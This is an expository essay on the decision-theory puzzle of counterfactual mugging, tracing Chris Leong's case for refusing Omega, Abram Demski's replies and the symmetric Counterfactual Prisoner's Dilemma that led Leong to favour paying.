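# Chris Leong's challenge: why should an agent pay in counterfactual mugging?

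## The problem, and Leong's case for refusing

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It involves a bargain that looks excellent before a coin lands and like a plain loss afterwards. Theories of rational choice that agree about most ordinary decisions disagree about this one. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in 2009 in a post called *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. On 17 December 2019, Chris Leong asked on the same forum why anyone should pay. He leaned towards paying, but the usual reasons for it seemed to him either to assume their conclusion or to answer a different question.

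### Nesov's problem

Counterfactual mugging features Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices without error and never lies. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, so it asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You had never heard of the game before, you will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

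A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing it might observe. Two policies matter here, paying on tails and refusing on tails. Before the toss, an agent with the paying policy faces an even chance of losing $100 and an even chance of gaining $10,000, which comes to

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A refuser gains and loses nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her policy is worth $0. If the coin lands tails, paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0. This result is unsurprising, since tails was always as likely as heads, but the $5,000 that heads contributed to the expected value of paying is no longer part of the calculation.

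An agent who knew of the game in advance could protect the $4,950 by precommitting, or binding herself beforehand to pay. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses Omega. Once she has signed, she prefers to pay even if she considers only the tails outcome, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. But Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss. In a postscript, he also addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a truly random toss has both outcomes, each in its own branch of the universe. A payer could then console herself that a copy of her in another branch is $10,000 richer. Nesov therefore stipulates a coin that lands the same way in nearly all the branches, so that almost no copy of her receives the $10,000.

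*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game that needs no peculiar being or odd bargain. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice plays, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she always hides her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents a game. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that every hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card, or 50 cents a game on average. Alice therefore does better by always hiding, which means that when she draws a low card, she has to give up 25 cents she could save by showing it, for the sake of a high card she didn't draw.

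### What four decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. Handing over the money on tails causes a loss of $100 and no gain, so an agent who follows CDT keeps it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what one should expect on learning that one had done them. The agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so learning that she paid would tell her only that she is $100 poorer, and an agent who follows EDT therefore also refuses.

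Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) later in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and used counterfactual mugging as his first example. An agent who follows UDT chooses the policy that is best according to her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything, and sticks to it whatever she observes. Dai wrote the game as a few lines of computer code in which the agent starts with $100. If we swap the sides of his coin to match Nesov's, an agent who pays ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while one who refuses ends with $100 either way. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, the same figure as in Nesov's version, so the agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, points out that learning the coin landed tails makes no difference to her, because the theory has no step at which she would remove heads from the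 calculation.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later relative. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should treat her choice as the output of a mathematical function, and pick the output that would be best given that every computation of the function returns it, including the one in a predictor's model of her. They do not discuss counterfactual mugging by name, but their formula implies that she should pay. While a CDT agent responds to an observation by discarding the cases in which it is false, an FDT agent responds by changing which output she imagines setting, in this case the output for the input "the coin landed tails and Omega is asking". If she sets it to "pay", she loses $100 on tails and receives $10,000 on heads, each still with probability one half, so the expected value is again $4,950. *Characterising Decision Theories with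 Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) supports this reading, since it analyses the original definition of FDT as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causality.

The dispute between CDT and EDT therefore has little to do with this case. The agent's choice depends instead on whether she is updateful, choosing the act that is best given everything she has observed so far, or updateless, choosing the policy that was best before the observation. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that updateless agents are so called because they pick a policy before they update on what they see. However, as *Embedded Agency* notes, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. Nesov's agent had never heard of Omega's game.

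### The case for refusing

Leong's refuser accepts the arithmetic. She agrees that on heads her disposition would have cost her $10,000. But she knows the coin landed tails, and she can't see how heads bears on which of her two available acts is better. (One sentence of Leong's post has the coin landing heads at this point, though his own setup requires tails.) Leong was careful to say that she considers the loss on heads irrelevant and doesn't deny it, so describing the loss again doesn't answer her. Citing the $4,950 doesn't answer her either, because it is an average that gives heads half the weight, and she disputes whether heads deserves any weight.

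Leong did not dispute that an agent who can precommit should do so. He asked about an agent who never had the chance. She would have promised to pay if someone had asked her in time, but Leong put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks she should act as though she had promised. He gave more credit to the argument that one would want to build an AI that pays, but noted that Omega could have set up its game before anybody built the AI.

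Why does the missing promise matter here, when many of the same people think it does not matter in Newcomb's problem? In that older puzzle, Omega sets out two boxes and leaves. Box A is open and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since her choice can no longer affect what is in them, and gets $1,000. An agent who takes only box B gets $1,000,000. She never committed to taking one box, but by acting as though she had, she discovers that Omega had in effect treated her as committed. According to Leong, the reverse happens in counterfactual mugging. When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, she would like to be someone who was never committed to paying, and if she acts like such a person by refusing, she finds that she was one.

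In both problems, the act reveals the disposition. Whoever pays Omega turns out to have been a payer all along, just as whoever takes one box turns out to have been a one-boxer. The difference is whether the agent profits in the actual world. The one-boxer does, because her disposition leaves her with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The payer ends up $100 poorer, though her disposition would have made her rich in a world that she knows did not come about. So someone who takes one box for the money does not yet have any reason to pay Omega.

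A harder comparison for Leong is Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss at length. A driver who finds an agent dying in the desert will take her to the city only after predicting that she will pay $1,000 on arrival. An agent who follows CDT or EDT sees nothing to gain by paying once she is in the city, since her life is already saved. The case resembles counterfactual mugging in that the agent pays after the rescue, or the coin toss, is over. But if the driver never errs, no refuser ever reaches the city, and everyone who does was saved because she is someone who pays. Omega makes its request to payers and refusers alike whenever the coin lands tails, so a refuser can be in the position of being asked. One can therefore pay the driver and still accept Leong's case for refusing Omega.

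Leong's boldest move was to borrow a slogan from the other camp. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* criticizes people who take both boxes and admit that one-boxers end up richer, but insist that taking both was the reasonable choice. "Rational agents should WIN," he wrote, so an agent should drop any way of reasoning that predictably leaves her poor. She can just take box B, without believing that her choice caused it to be filled. Leong makes the same argument for refusing in counterfactual mugging. The agent can just keep the $100, whatever elegant theory tells her to pay. Nesov had anticipated this argument. His post ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a merely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning, and one commenter thought that an agent wins by judging from what she knows when Omega asks, "at least in this world".

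How much this proves depends on which agents one counts. Yudkowsky advised looking at which agents leave with the most money and working backwards from them to a theory of what is reasonable. Among all the agents for whom Omega tosses a coin, payers average $4,950 and refusers $0. Among those who see tails, payers lose $100 and refusers lose nothing. When someone in the discussion under Leong's post suggested asking which algorithm wins, Leong answered that one has to decide which group to look at before running the experiment, and that after deciding there is no need to run it. That decision isn't needed in Newcomb's problem, because with a perfect predictor two-boxers don't come out ahead of one-boxers in any grouping of the players.

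Yudkowsky's other test, that a rational agent should never envy someone else's mere choice, also fails to settle the question. If the coin lands tails, a payer can envy a refuser, who differs from her only in having kept the money. If it lands heads, a refuser can envy a payer, who got $10,000 for a choice she never actually had to make. Both sides can therefore appeal to the test, which is enough for Leong, who wanted to stop payers from claiming it as their own. This does not show that refusing is right, and Yudkowsky later developed, with Soares, a theory on which the agent pays.

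### Caring about counterfactual selves

Leong has two objections to the argument that the agent should pay because she cares about the person she would have been on heads. The first is that a counterfactual seems to be part of our description of the world rather than the world itself, and it is unclear why anyone should give up real money for something that exists only in a description. The many-worlds reply, that the other self is real and lives in another branch, does not apply to Nesov's coin.

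His other objection would hold even if counterfactual selves were real. We can imagine an agent who enjoys being hit on the head with a hammer, and it should be at least as easy to imagine one who doesn't care what would have happened to her if the coin had landed heads. Decision theory ordinarily takes an agent's preferences as given and asks how she should act on them, so if the case for paying rests on a particular preference, it gives agents who lack that preference no reason to pay. This seems the stronger of the two objections, since it needs no view about what exists. It also explains why Leong was not satisfied with an answer that many people would find appealing. He wanted to know whether an agent who cares only about how her own actual life goes makes a mistake by refusing.

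Some commenters under Nesov's post tried to make the other self real in a different way. Omega might predict your choice by running a simulation of you, which would hear the same speech about tails. Suppose Omega runs one simulation if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Then when you hear "tails", you have an even chance of being the simulation. If you are, agreeing to pay earns the real you $10,000; if you aren't, it costs you $100. Agreeing therefore gains $4,950 on average, and this time you can reach that figure without ignoring anything you have observed.

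The argument is neat, but it adds two assumptions to the problem. The first is that Omega predicts what you would do by creating someone who hears its speech. Nesov says only that Omega can work out what you would do, and it might do that without creating anyone. The second is that the simulated agent cares about money that somebody else will spend. If she cares only about herself, and Omega switches her off once she has answered, she has no reason to pay. The argument therefore fails for selfish agents, who were also the reason that caring was an unsatisfactory answer.

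### Hedging against being wrong

The remaining answer concedes a good deal to the refuser. Say that her reasoning is probably correct. Philosophers are often wrong, the possible prize is large, and $100 is not much, so she should pay to be on the safe side. Leong remarks that even a 1/50 chance of being wrong would be enough. He does not show where the figure comes from, but a plausible reconstruction is easy to give. Let *q* be the refuser's probability that the updateless analysis is right after all. If it is right, paying is worth $4,950. If it is wrong, paying wastes $100. Paying comes out ahead when

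4,950*q* − 100(1 − *q*) > 0,

that is, when *q* exceeds 100/5,050, or about 1.98%. At exactly 1/50 the hedge is worth $99 − $98, a profit of one dollar. A rougher sum, setting the $100 against the $5,000 that heads contributes, gives 1/50 on the nose.

Leong thinks this is fine advice for someone who really meets Omega, but useless to someone who wants to understand what a decision is. An agent who pays as a hedge has learned only that an error would be expensive, not whether the refuser's reasoning contains one. The sum is also questionable. The $4,950 is a value judged before the toss and the $100 is a loss judged after it, so adding them assumes that the two theories' values are on the same scale.

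The hedge also depends on Nesov's choice of numbers. If the prize on heads were $101 instead of $10,000, paying would be worth 50 cents before the toss (0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100), so an updateless agent who cares only about expected money would still pay. The hedger's condition would become 0.5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) > 0, so she would pay only if she were more than 99.5% confident that the updateless analysis is right.

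## The reply that decision theory is done in advance

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, gave the longest answer to Leong's question. The agent who refuses to pay in Leong's challenge points out that she never promised to. Demski replied that the case for paying depends on the fact that people who compare decision theories are preparing for choices they haven't faced yet, so it doesn't require her to have promised anything.

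### From programming an AI to choosing for oneself

Demski drew on a remark by the LessWrong contributor cousin_it, which Leong had quoted in his post. cousin_it said that he usually asks which decision theory we would want to program into an AI, given that others might copy it or inspect its source code. This approach makes counterfactual mugging easy, because a programmer who doesn't know how the coin will land would program the AI to pay. Leong called this a very good point. But he thought the puzzle might also clarify what a decision is, and he found the question "kind of cool" and wanted an answer even if it had no use.

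Demski saw no reason to limit the approach to machines. When he theorises about decisions, he is partly working out how he would like to decide later, much as a programmer works out how her program should decide. Elsewhere he described a chain from evolution through culture and upbringing to a person's current thoughts, and he denied that any link is special. Leong also saw little distinction between humans and AIs, though he thought the argument was slightly harder to make for people because they can't bind themselves perfectly.

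Demski's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People work out theories of decision in order to guide decisions they will make later.
2. They should therefore judge a theory by the expected value of adopting it, as they estimate that value now.
3. By this standard, a theory on which one pays Omega beats a theory on which one refuses.
4. An agent who starts out with CDT or EDT, and chooses her future procedure by this standard, will arrive at UDT.

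One might object to judging theories this way because bad consequences don't justify rejecting a belief. Demski answered that a way of making decisions is not a belief about the world, and that its whole point is to win. He judged principles by their expected utility, not by whether they preserve our present opinions, since the latter test would protect any opinion. If the agent plans to reconsider when Omega turns up, he wanted to know which principles she will use, because principles that tell her to keep the money already look bad today.

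His everyday example is a trip to the grocery store. It is sensible for someone to set out, learn that the store is closed, and go home. But it would be strange for her to set out thinking that she should go to the store even if it is closed, and then go home on learning that it is. A CDT agent does something like this in counterfactual mugging. On Monday she hopes that she will hand over the $100 if the coin lands tails on Tuesday. On Tuesday it lands tails and she keeps the money, even though her plan already accounted for that outcome.

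A refuser can answer that counterfactual mugging differs from the shopper's case. What a shopper does at a closed store matters only if the store is closed, so her plan and her later judgement compare the same outcomes. What the agent does on tails also matters on heads, because Omega pays her on heads only if she would pay on tails. She counts both outcomes when she plans on Monday, but only tails when she decides on Tuesday. Demski has shown that refusing doesn't fit her plan. She would admit this, but she can still ask why she should follow the plan. He anticipated one version of this reply, that her preferences have changed by Tuesday. He thought she could say this only with regret, since on Monday she would have prevented the change if she could.

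The step from EDT to UDT depends on which estimates the agent uses. If an EDT agent asks which procedure will do best by the estimates she will make in each future situation, she chooses EDT again, because EDT already ranks acts that way. Demski called this circular, since any theory would pass a test judged by its own standard. If she uses her present estimates, she chooses to pay, and she still pays when Omega asks because by then she follows the new procedure. Leong wondered whether a defender of CDT could use the same argument in Newcomb's problem. Demski said no, because CDT does worse there by his present estimates.

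However, the claim that a CDT agent would arrive at UDT is too strong. Suppose that Omega examines the agent and seals its prediction on Sunday, she picks her procedure on Monday, and the coin lands on Tuesday. An EDT agent would treat her choice to become a payer as evidence that Omega predicted she would pay, so she would still expect $4,950. A CDT agent would reason that her choice can't change the sealed prediction, so becoming a payer would only cause an even chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $50. She would therefore adopt a procedure that refuses to pay when Omega's prediction was made before she adopted it. And if the coin has already landed tails and the agent knows it, neither theory gives her a reason to become a payer for that game. Demski later said something similar, that a CDT agent settles which muggings she will pay at the moment she modifies herself.

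Demski expected a further objection, that the theory with the highest expected value need not be the true one. He replied that highly capable agents would pay, because they would modify themselves to act as they would have committed to act. Anyone who wants to understand such agents, or become more like them, should therefore study the theory on which one pays. He was curious to hear what else "the right decision theory" might be, but doubted that it would make him lose interest in this one. This is a good reason to study the theory, but it is less helpful to someone who has never modified herself and wants to know whether to pay now that the coin has landed.

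### How much belongs in the prior

Demski, who had recently been arguing against UDT, warned that much of his argument for paying "crumbles to dust" for agents with bounded rationality, whose limited reasoning keeps them from working out everything that follows from what they know. Such an agent can't list the best response to every possible observation, and she may rightly abandon a plan after more thought even if she has observed nothing new. Demski had become pessimistic about ideas like UDT for agents who are part of the world they reason about, but he still thought it right to pay, for something like the reasons he had given.

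He also allowed that UDT leaves open how much information the agent should put into her prior. Omega could replace the coin with a digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and paying $10,000 if it is even, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on odd. Let *p* be the prior probability of even. The agent should adopt the paying policy when

10,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 0,

that is, when *p* is greater than 100/10,100, or about 1%. For a distant digit that she can't compute, *p* is one half, so she pays. But the first digit of pi is 3, and hardly anyone would start from a prior that gives even a 1% chance to its being even. Demski thought it sensible to refuse in that case. With the fifth digit, he said, we can't call either paying or refusing absolutely right or wrong.

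This matters for the ordinary coin too, because an agent whose prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails will refuse to pay and can still call herself updateless. Demski accepted this, but thought that the only people who would want to create such an agent were "parents" who already knew the result and weren't inclined to be updateless about it themselves. That is a good answer to a designer who is choosing a prior before the toss. But Leong said he was interested in precisely the question of how much to put into the prior. Telling his agent to be updateless doesn't help her until someone also tells her which of the things she knows to leave out of her prior.

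### The mugging already under way

Leong did not object to committing to UDT for all future muggings. He accepted that a conflict between plan and act counts against a decision procedure, but not conclusively, since it might persuade someone to give up $100 but not to submit to torture. He also took the argument slightly further than Demski had, noting that even if Omega set up a game before someone was born, she might still have time to resolve to pay in any such game before she hears about it. The remaining case was the person who first thinks about the matter when Omega is already standing in front of her with the result.

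Demski treated Leong's agent as still learning. He argued that no agent is perfect from the start, so any agent may refuse a few muggings before it settles on paying, and whether those refusals were irrational depends on its prior. He was willing to leave the choice in a single mugging up to the agent, and said it was clear only that an agent shouldn't keep refusing forever. Leong replied that his agent meets Omega only once, so this sounded a lot like saying that she may reasonably refuse.

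Demski more or less agreed, but argued that the concession means little. In a pure one-shot case an agent "can do anything at all", because it hasn't had a chance to learn. But agents are built or evolve, he said, and they face more than one decision. He saw no difference in principle between building or evolving an agent and thinking ahead. An agent can also prepare for a game it has never played by reasoning about similar ones, an idea Demski had written about before in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018). His example under Leong's post was a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. It gets better at one problem by working through many others, which he considered very similar to having played the game many times.

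Leong agreed that every agent has a history. But his agent could have learned about Omega by watching other players, or from a witness she trusts, and he didn't see why that should make her single game part of a series. Demski asked why she should reason any differently from an agent who learned by playing. One reason is that repetition changes the incentives. If Omega's later predictions depend on what a player does now, even an updateful player should pay, because paying today wins her $10,000 on some later toss. Leong's agent will never play again, so she doesn't have that reason to pay.

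Leong raised the stakes to make the single case harder to dismiss. Suppose you must let Omega cut off your hand, and it would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. Before the toss, this is still a good trade for anyone who would rather lose a hand than die. Afterwards, it is very tempting to keep the hand. The larger loss also makes it much less attractive to agree merely in case the refuser's reasoning is wrong. If you value your life ten times as much as your hand, agreeing on those grounds requires about 18% confidence in the updateless analysis, compared with about 2% in the earlier calculation.

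Demski appealed to trust between people. Suppose someone would risk great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same for them, and you find that you can save theirs by giving up your hand. He said this is a good deal, since your life could have been the one in danger. Leong answered that this won't persuade an agent who doesn't care what would have happened to her in other circumstances. Demski disagreed, because people can see the sense in such a bargain even if they never thought about it beforehand. But in his example the other person is alive and will die without your help, whereas in Omega's game nobody in the actual world gains anything from the hand that Omega takes.

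Leong also objected that thinking about decisions before making them isn't the same as thinking about them timelessly. Even the refuser thinks before she decides, while Omega waits for her answer. Demski's argument works only if she did her thinking before she was in the situation.

### Two charges of circularity

Demski repeatedly pointed out that agents who weigh both sides of the coin do better on average. Leong replied that this is a circular argument for considering counterfactuals when we decide, because the average already includes the counterfactuals whose relevance is in dispute.

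Demski made the same charge against Leong. He argued that the agent's knowledge that she isn't in the heads world is a problem only for someone who already assumes that she should reason updatefully. He also said that Leong had misdescribed the argument. The people taking the average are those discussing the puzzle, who are thinking ahead and for whom both results are possible. Without the possibility of heads, he added, it would be a different problem, in which Omega asks for $100 out of the blue.

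Leong was not persuaded, because the puzzle requires heads only as something that could have happened but didn't, and it isn't clear that this should affect a choice. He called the claim that decision theory exists to guide our future selves "an attempt at proof-by-definition". But he admitted that he had no first-principles argument for his own starting point. He had taken the updateful view as the default because he thought the average person begins there, and had looked for an argument strong enough to overturn it. Demski suspected that the average person thinks more about duty, honour and consistency, which serve some of the same purposes as updatelessness. By this stage Leong believed that one should reason updatelessly, for a reason he had found elsewhere, so he and Demski were arguing about the justification for paying rather than whether to pay.

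Leong's charge holds against anyone who tells the refuser to pay simply because payers do better on average. Demski sometimes argued that way, as he did about the hand, but his four-step argument avoids the charge. In that argument, the average is taken by someone who doesn't yet know how the coin will land. Even an updateful agent in her position gives heads half the weight. She needs no special view about counterfactuals to do this, because as far as she knows the coin could still land heads.

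But that argument only supports becoming a payer, and Leong's agent, who already knows the result, never became one. For the argument to apply to her, Demski has to add that she should act on the procedure she would have chosen, which is what Leong had asked someone to justify. Demski came close to granting the point. He wrote that his argument would make no sense, and Leong's would, if people did decision theory in order to make the decision in front of them, which is what Leong's agent is doing.

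Demski is also right to object that Leong never showed that an agent should count only the world she knows she is in. This is a fairly small problem for Leong, because he was testing arguments for paying and didn't need to prove that refusing is right. It is a bigger problem for someone convinced that she should refuse. She needs a reason to ignore the case where the coin landed heads, and "it didn't happen" is a reason only for people who already decide as she does.

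### Good dispositions and bad acts

Some philosophers think the best decision procedure to have may produce the wrong act. Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal, used this distinction to criticise the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer demands $1 for his silence. He is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a position again. According to Schwarz, FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people who refuse alone. Schwarz found this irrelevant because, in his words, "You are being blackmailed."

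Schwarz allowed that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, and that an engineer designing an agent could take this into account. She could also build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, whom blackmailers would avoid too. But he didn't think this made FDT's advice correct. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can likewise say that it would have been good to be disposed to pay, but that this disposition now leads to a bad act. In the comments under his post, Schwarz added that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. Demski believed nearly the opposite, that we can't learn much from a situation until we ask how the agent came to be in it. Schwarz thought neither side could prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

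One could try to avoid this dispute by denying that the agent knows what situation she is in. Demski suggested in passing that she might be Omega's simulation, as had some commenters under Nesov's post. Leong thought this reasoning was imprecise and that he should write a separate post about it. The LessWrong user dxu had similarly replied to the blackmail case that the person facing the blackmailer may be hypothetical, and that her decision determines whether she is. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

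A perfect simulation of Schwarz would be just as sure, so his answer works less well against Demski's suggestion than against dxu's. But it is odd for a defender of updatelessness to rely on Demski's suggestion, since it would also give an updateful agent a reason to pay.

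## The symmetric problem that changed Leong's mind

The argument that persuaded Leong to pay came from a separate exchange with cousin_it. Leong challenged him to say what is wrong with an agent who sees tails and then stops caring about the person she would have been on heads.

cousin_it replied with a symmetric version of the mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you how it landed, and asks for $100 whichever side came up. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed the other way. Leong answered that he had stumbled on the same argument that morning, and that it seemed the most persuasive one for paying. cousin_it didn't plan to write it up and suggested that Leong do so, with a link to his comment as an independent discovery. The problem became known as the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma.

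### The four policies

Because Omega now makes its request on both sides of the coin, an agent can have any of four policies.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The new game amounts to two counterfactual muggings on a single coin toss, one with the request on tails and the other on heads. An agent who pays only on tails gets the same as a payer in Nesov's problem. An agent who always pays loses $100 in one mugging and collects $10,000 from the other, however the coin lands.

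The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In that problem, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both testify than if both stay silent. Here the two prisoners are the agent who sees heads and the agent she would have been on tails. Suppose she sees heads. If Omega predicted that she would pay on tails, she gets $9,900 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. If it predicted that she would refuse on tails, she loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. Whichever prediction Omega made, refusing leaves her $100 better off, and the same is true if she sees tails. Yet an agent who follows this reasoning whether she sees heads or tails gets nothing, while one who always pays gets $9,900.

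A refuser who cares only about her actual life is $9,900 worse off in that life than someone who always pays, so this time Leong didn't need the kind of average he had rejected as circular. He told Demski that the result was mathematical and needed few assumptions, so it depended less on philosophical claims that are hard to evaluate. He found it hard not to conclude that the updateful view "doesn't quite succeed on its own terms". He also considered caring about counterfactual selves only in cases that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, but thought this compromise was "an unprincipled fudge".

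cousin_it added that he couldn't think of a situation in which the agent who doesn't care about counterfactual selves is certain to get more. There is a simple reason for this, provided that the payoffs depend only on the agent's policy. If some policy did better than the updateless agent's on both heads and tails, it would also have a higher average, and she would have chosen it. Omega could still favour the other agent by paying people for reasoning updatefully whatever they do, but then it would be rewarding a way of thinking and not a policy.

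### A side bet on the coin

cousin_it also looked for a guaranteed gain in the original problem. Suppose that a payer and a refuser can each bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. If the refuser bets *X* dollars on heads, she ends with *X* on heads and −*X* on tails. The payer can bet *X* − 5,050 on heads, or, if that number is negative, 5,050 − *X* on tails. She then ends with

heads: 10,000 + (*X* − 5,050) = 4,950 + *X*

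tails: −100 − (*X* − 5,050) = 4,950 − *X*.

The payer can choose her bet so that she ends up $4,950 ahead of the refuser however the coin lands. If the refuser doesn't bet, for example, the payer bets $5,050 on tails and ends with $4,950 either way. Without a bet, she would be $10,100 better off on heads than on tails, and staking half that amount evens out the difference. The refuser can't bet in a way that puts him ahead of her on both heads and tails. Bets at even odds average zero, so the payer's average stays $4,950 higher whatever the two of them bet, and she must come out ahead on at least one side.

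Leong doubted that this works, because Nesov's agent has no warning before the toss. With a warning, she could precommit. The argument also has a weakness that the symmetric problem lacks. If the coin lands tails, the payer's $5,050 comes from whoever took her bet, and she keeps it whether or not she pays Omega, so she would do better to collect her winnings and refuse. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, the money comes from Omega, which pays only those it expects would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

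### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Leong later replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega tells you whether the digit is odd or even, asks for $100 either way, and pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had it told you the opposite. Leong had at first assumed that such a version was impossible. Unlike the result of a coin flip, the digit couldn't have been different.

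He then asked whether the coin really could have landed tails. If the universe is deterministic, it could only have landed the way it did. The coin still differs from the digit, because we can describe two consistent worlds, one with heads and one with tails, that both fit what the agent knew before the toss. With the digit, one of the two descriptions contains a contradiction, even if the agent lacks the computing power to find it. But Leong concluded that this difference doesn't matter to the game as long as Omega has something definite to predict.

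To provide this, he treated the agent as a map from inputs to outputs, like a computer program. We can then ask what she would do on receiving the message that the digit is odd, even if it may make no sense to ask what she would do in a world where an even digit is odd, because a message can be false or even contradictory and still produce a response. Leong had used the same idea for Parfit's hitchhiker. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city, but the driver can still predict how she would respond to the information that she had arrived. UDT also treats agents as maps from inputs to outputs, though Leong didn't know whether Dai had adopted the idea for this reason.

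With the prediction defined this way, the payoffs are the same as before. An agent who pays on either message gets $9,900, and one who never pays gets nothing.

Demski suggested changing the example instead. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Bob only needs to know how Alice plays, so nobody has to ask how Omega handles an impossible world. A pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict could deal Alice's card, so that the card depends on a mathematical fact. Leong agreed that Bob would always be predicting something coherent, but thought that in a single game Alice has no real reason to hide a low card unless she thinks Bob is a powerful predictor. Demski wasn't sure whether a similar trick would work for the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma.

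### Paying in one problem and refusing in the other

Leong thought that if one should pay when Omega makes its request on both sides of the coin, this supports paying in the original mugging, where Omega makes it only on tails. One LessWrong critic agreed about paying in the symmetric problem but saw no reason to extend that conclusion to the original.

The critic would pay in the symmetric problem because paying earns her $10,000 in the actual world. The agent's choice on heads and her predicted choice on tails come from the same way of deciding, so she can treat her own choice as settling the prediction. People often reason like this about the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of herself. She cooperates because the copy will do whatever she does, and she needn't care what happens to the copy. In Nesov's problem, by contrast, nothing the agent does on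 tails can bring her any money, and only the person she would have been on heads could benefit.

Leong conceded that paying in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't commit someone to paying in counterfactual mugging. But he thought the dilemma still refuted the rule that an agent should consider only the branches of reality that fit what she knows, which he later made more precise as Principle F. He argued that an agent who follows this rule refuses to pay whichever way the coin lands, and gets nothing. Since he regarded the rule as the strongest objection to paying in the original problem, he thought refuting it made the argument for paying there "much more compelling".

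The critic replied that this depends on what it means to consider another branch. It could mean asking what Omega predicted about tails to work out how much money the agent will receive on heads, just as a one-boxer thinks about what Omega predicted. It could also mean giving up her own money to benefit her counterfactual self, which is what paying in Nesov's problem requires. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma gives her a reason to do only the first. Leong eventually agreed that the objection was correct as it stood, and looked for a repair that would make the two sides unequal.

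Demski raised a related problem. Leong had written that an updateful agent gets $0, and Demski pointed out that this is true of CDT but not necessarily of EDT. Suppose an EDT agent sees heads. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicted she would pay on tails, given that she pays now, and let *b* be the same probability given that she refuses. She pays if

10,000*a* − 100 > 10,000*b*,

that is, if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point. If she believes that she decides in much the same way on both sides, she pays and gets $9,900. In the original exchange, Leong had answered a similar suggestion by saying that the two selves see different results, so their choices aren't necessarily linked. He now accepted Demski's point and said that he should have been more careful about what he was comparing.

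This also weakens Leong's complaint about an unprincipled compromise. An EDT agent who believes in the link pays in the symmetric problem and refuses in Nesov's. In both cases she follows the same rule, which is to ask what she should expect in the actual world if she pays.

Demski also did not think that the example forces anyone to consider other branches. Someone who pays here but not in counterfactual mugging would probably say that paying is guaranteed to be better even in her own branch. Demski has elsewhere called such cases "all-upside", meaning that an updateless agent does better in the situation she is actually in. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are also all-upside. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the benefit goes to another possible self. A purely selfish agent can therefore follow updateless advice in every all-upside case and still keep her $100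 on tails in counterfactual mugging.

### Can she refuse only this once?

Another dispute, under the post *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, was about whether an agent who refuses on one side must also refuse on the other. The post is about what decision problems leave unspecified. One can justify paying in counterfactual mugging by drawing a tree that starts with the toss and choosing the policy with the highest average payoff from there. But the post asks why the agent should calculate from the toss. The agent could also start from the moment of decision, her first conscious moment, or the beginning of space-time, since the universe she observes might be one outcome of a random process.

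Leong commented that the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma had overcome his scepticism about paying. The author thought the dilemma did not resolve the conflict between planning before the toss and choosing after it. Before the toss, the agent wants to pay on both sides and get $9,900. Once she knows the coin landed heads, she would rather refuse on heads and be someone who pays on tails, which gets her $10,000.

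Leong replied that she can't count on this. If she commits in advance to paying on tails only, she gets $10,000 on heads but loses $100 on tails. If she waits to see the coin and then refuses, she would have done the same had it landed the other way, so she gets nothing. The author asked why she had to settle on one policy at the beginning and stick to it, an assumption the post had questioned. Neither persuaded the other, and Leong ended the discussion.

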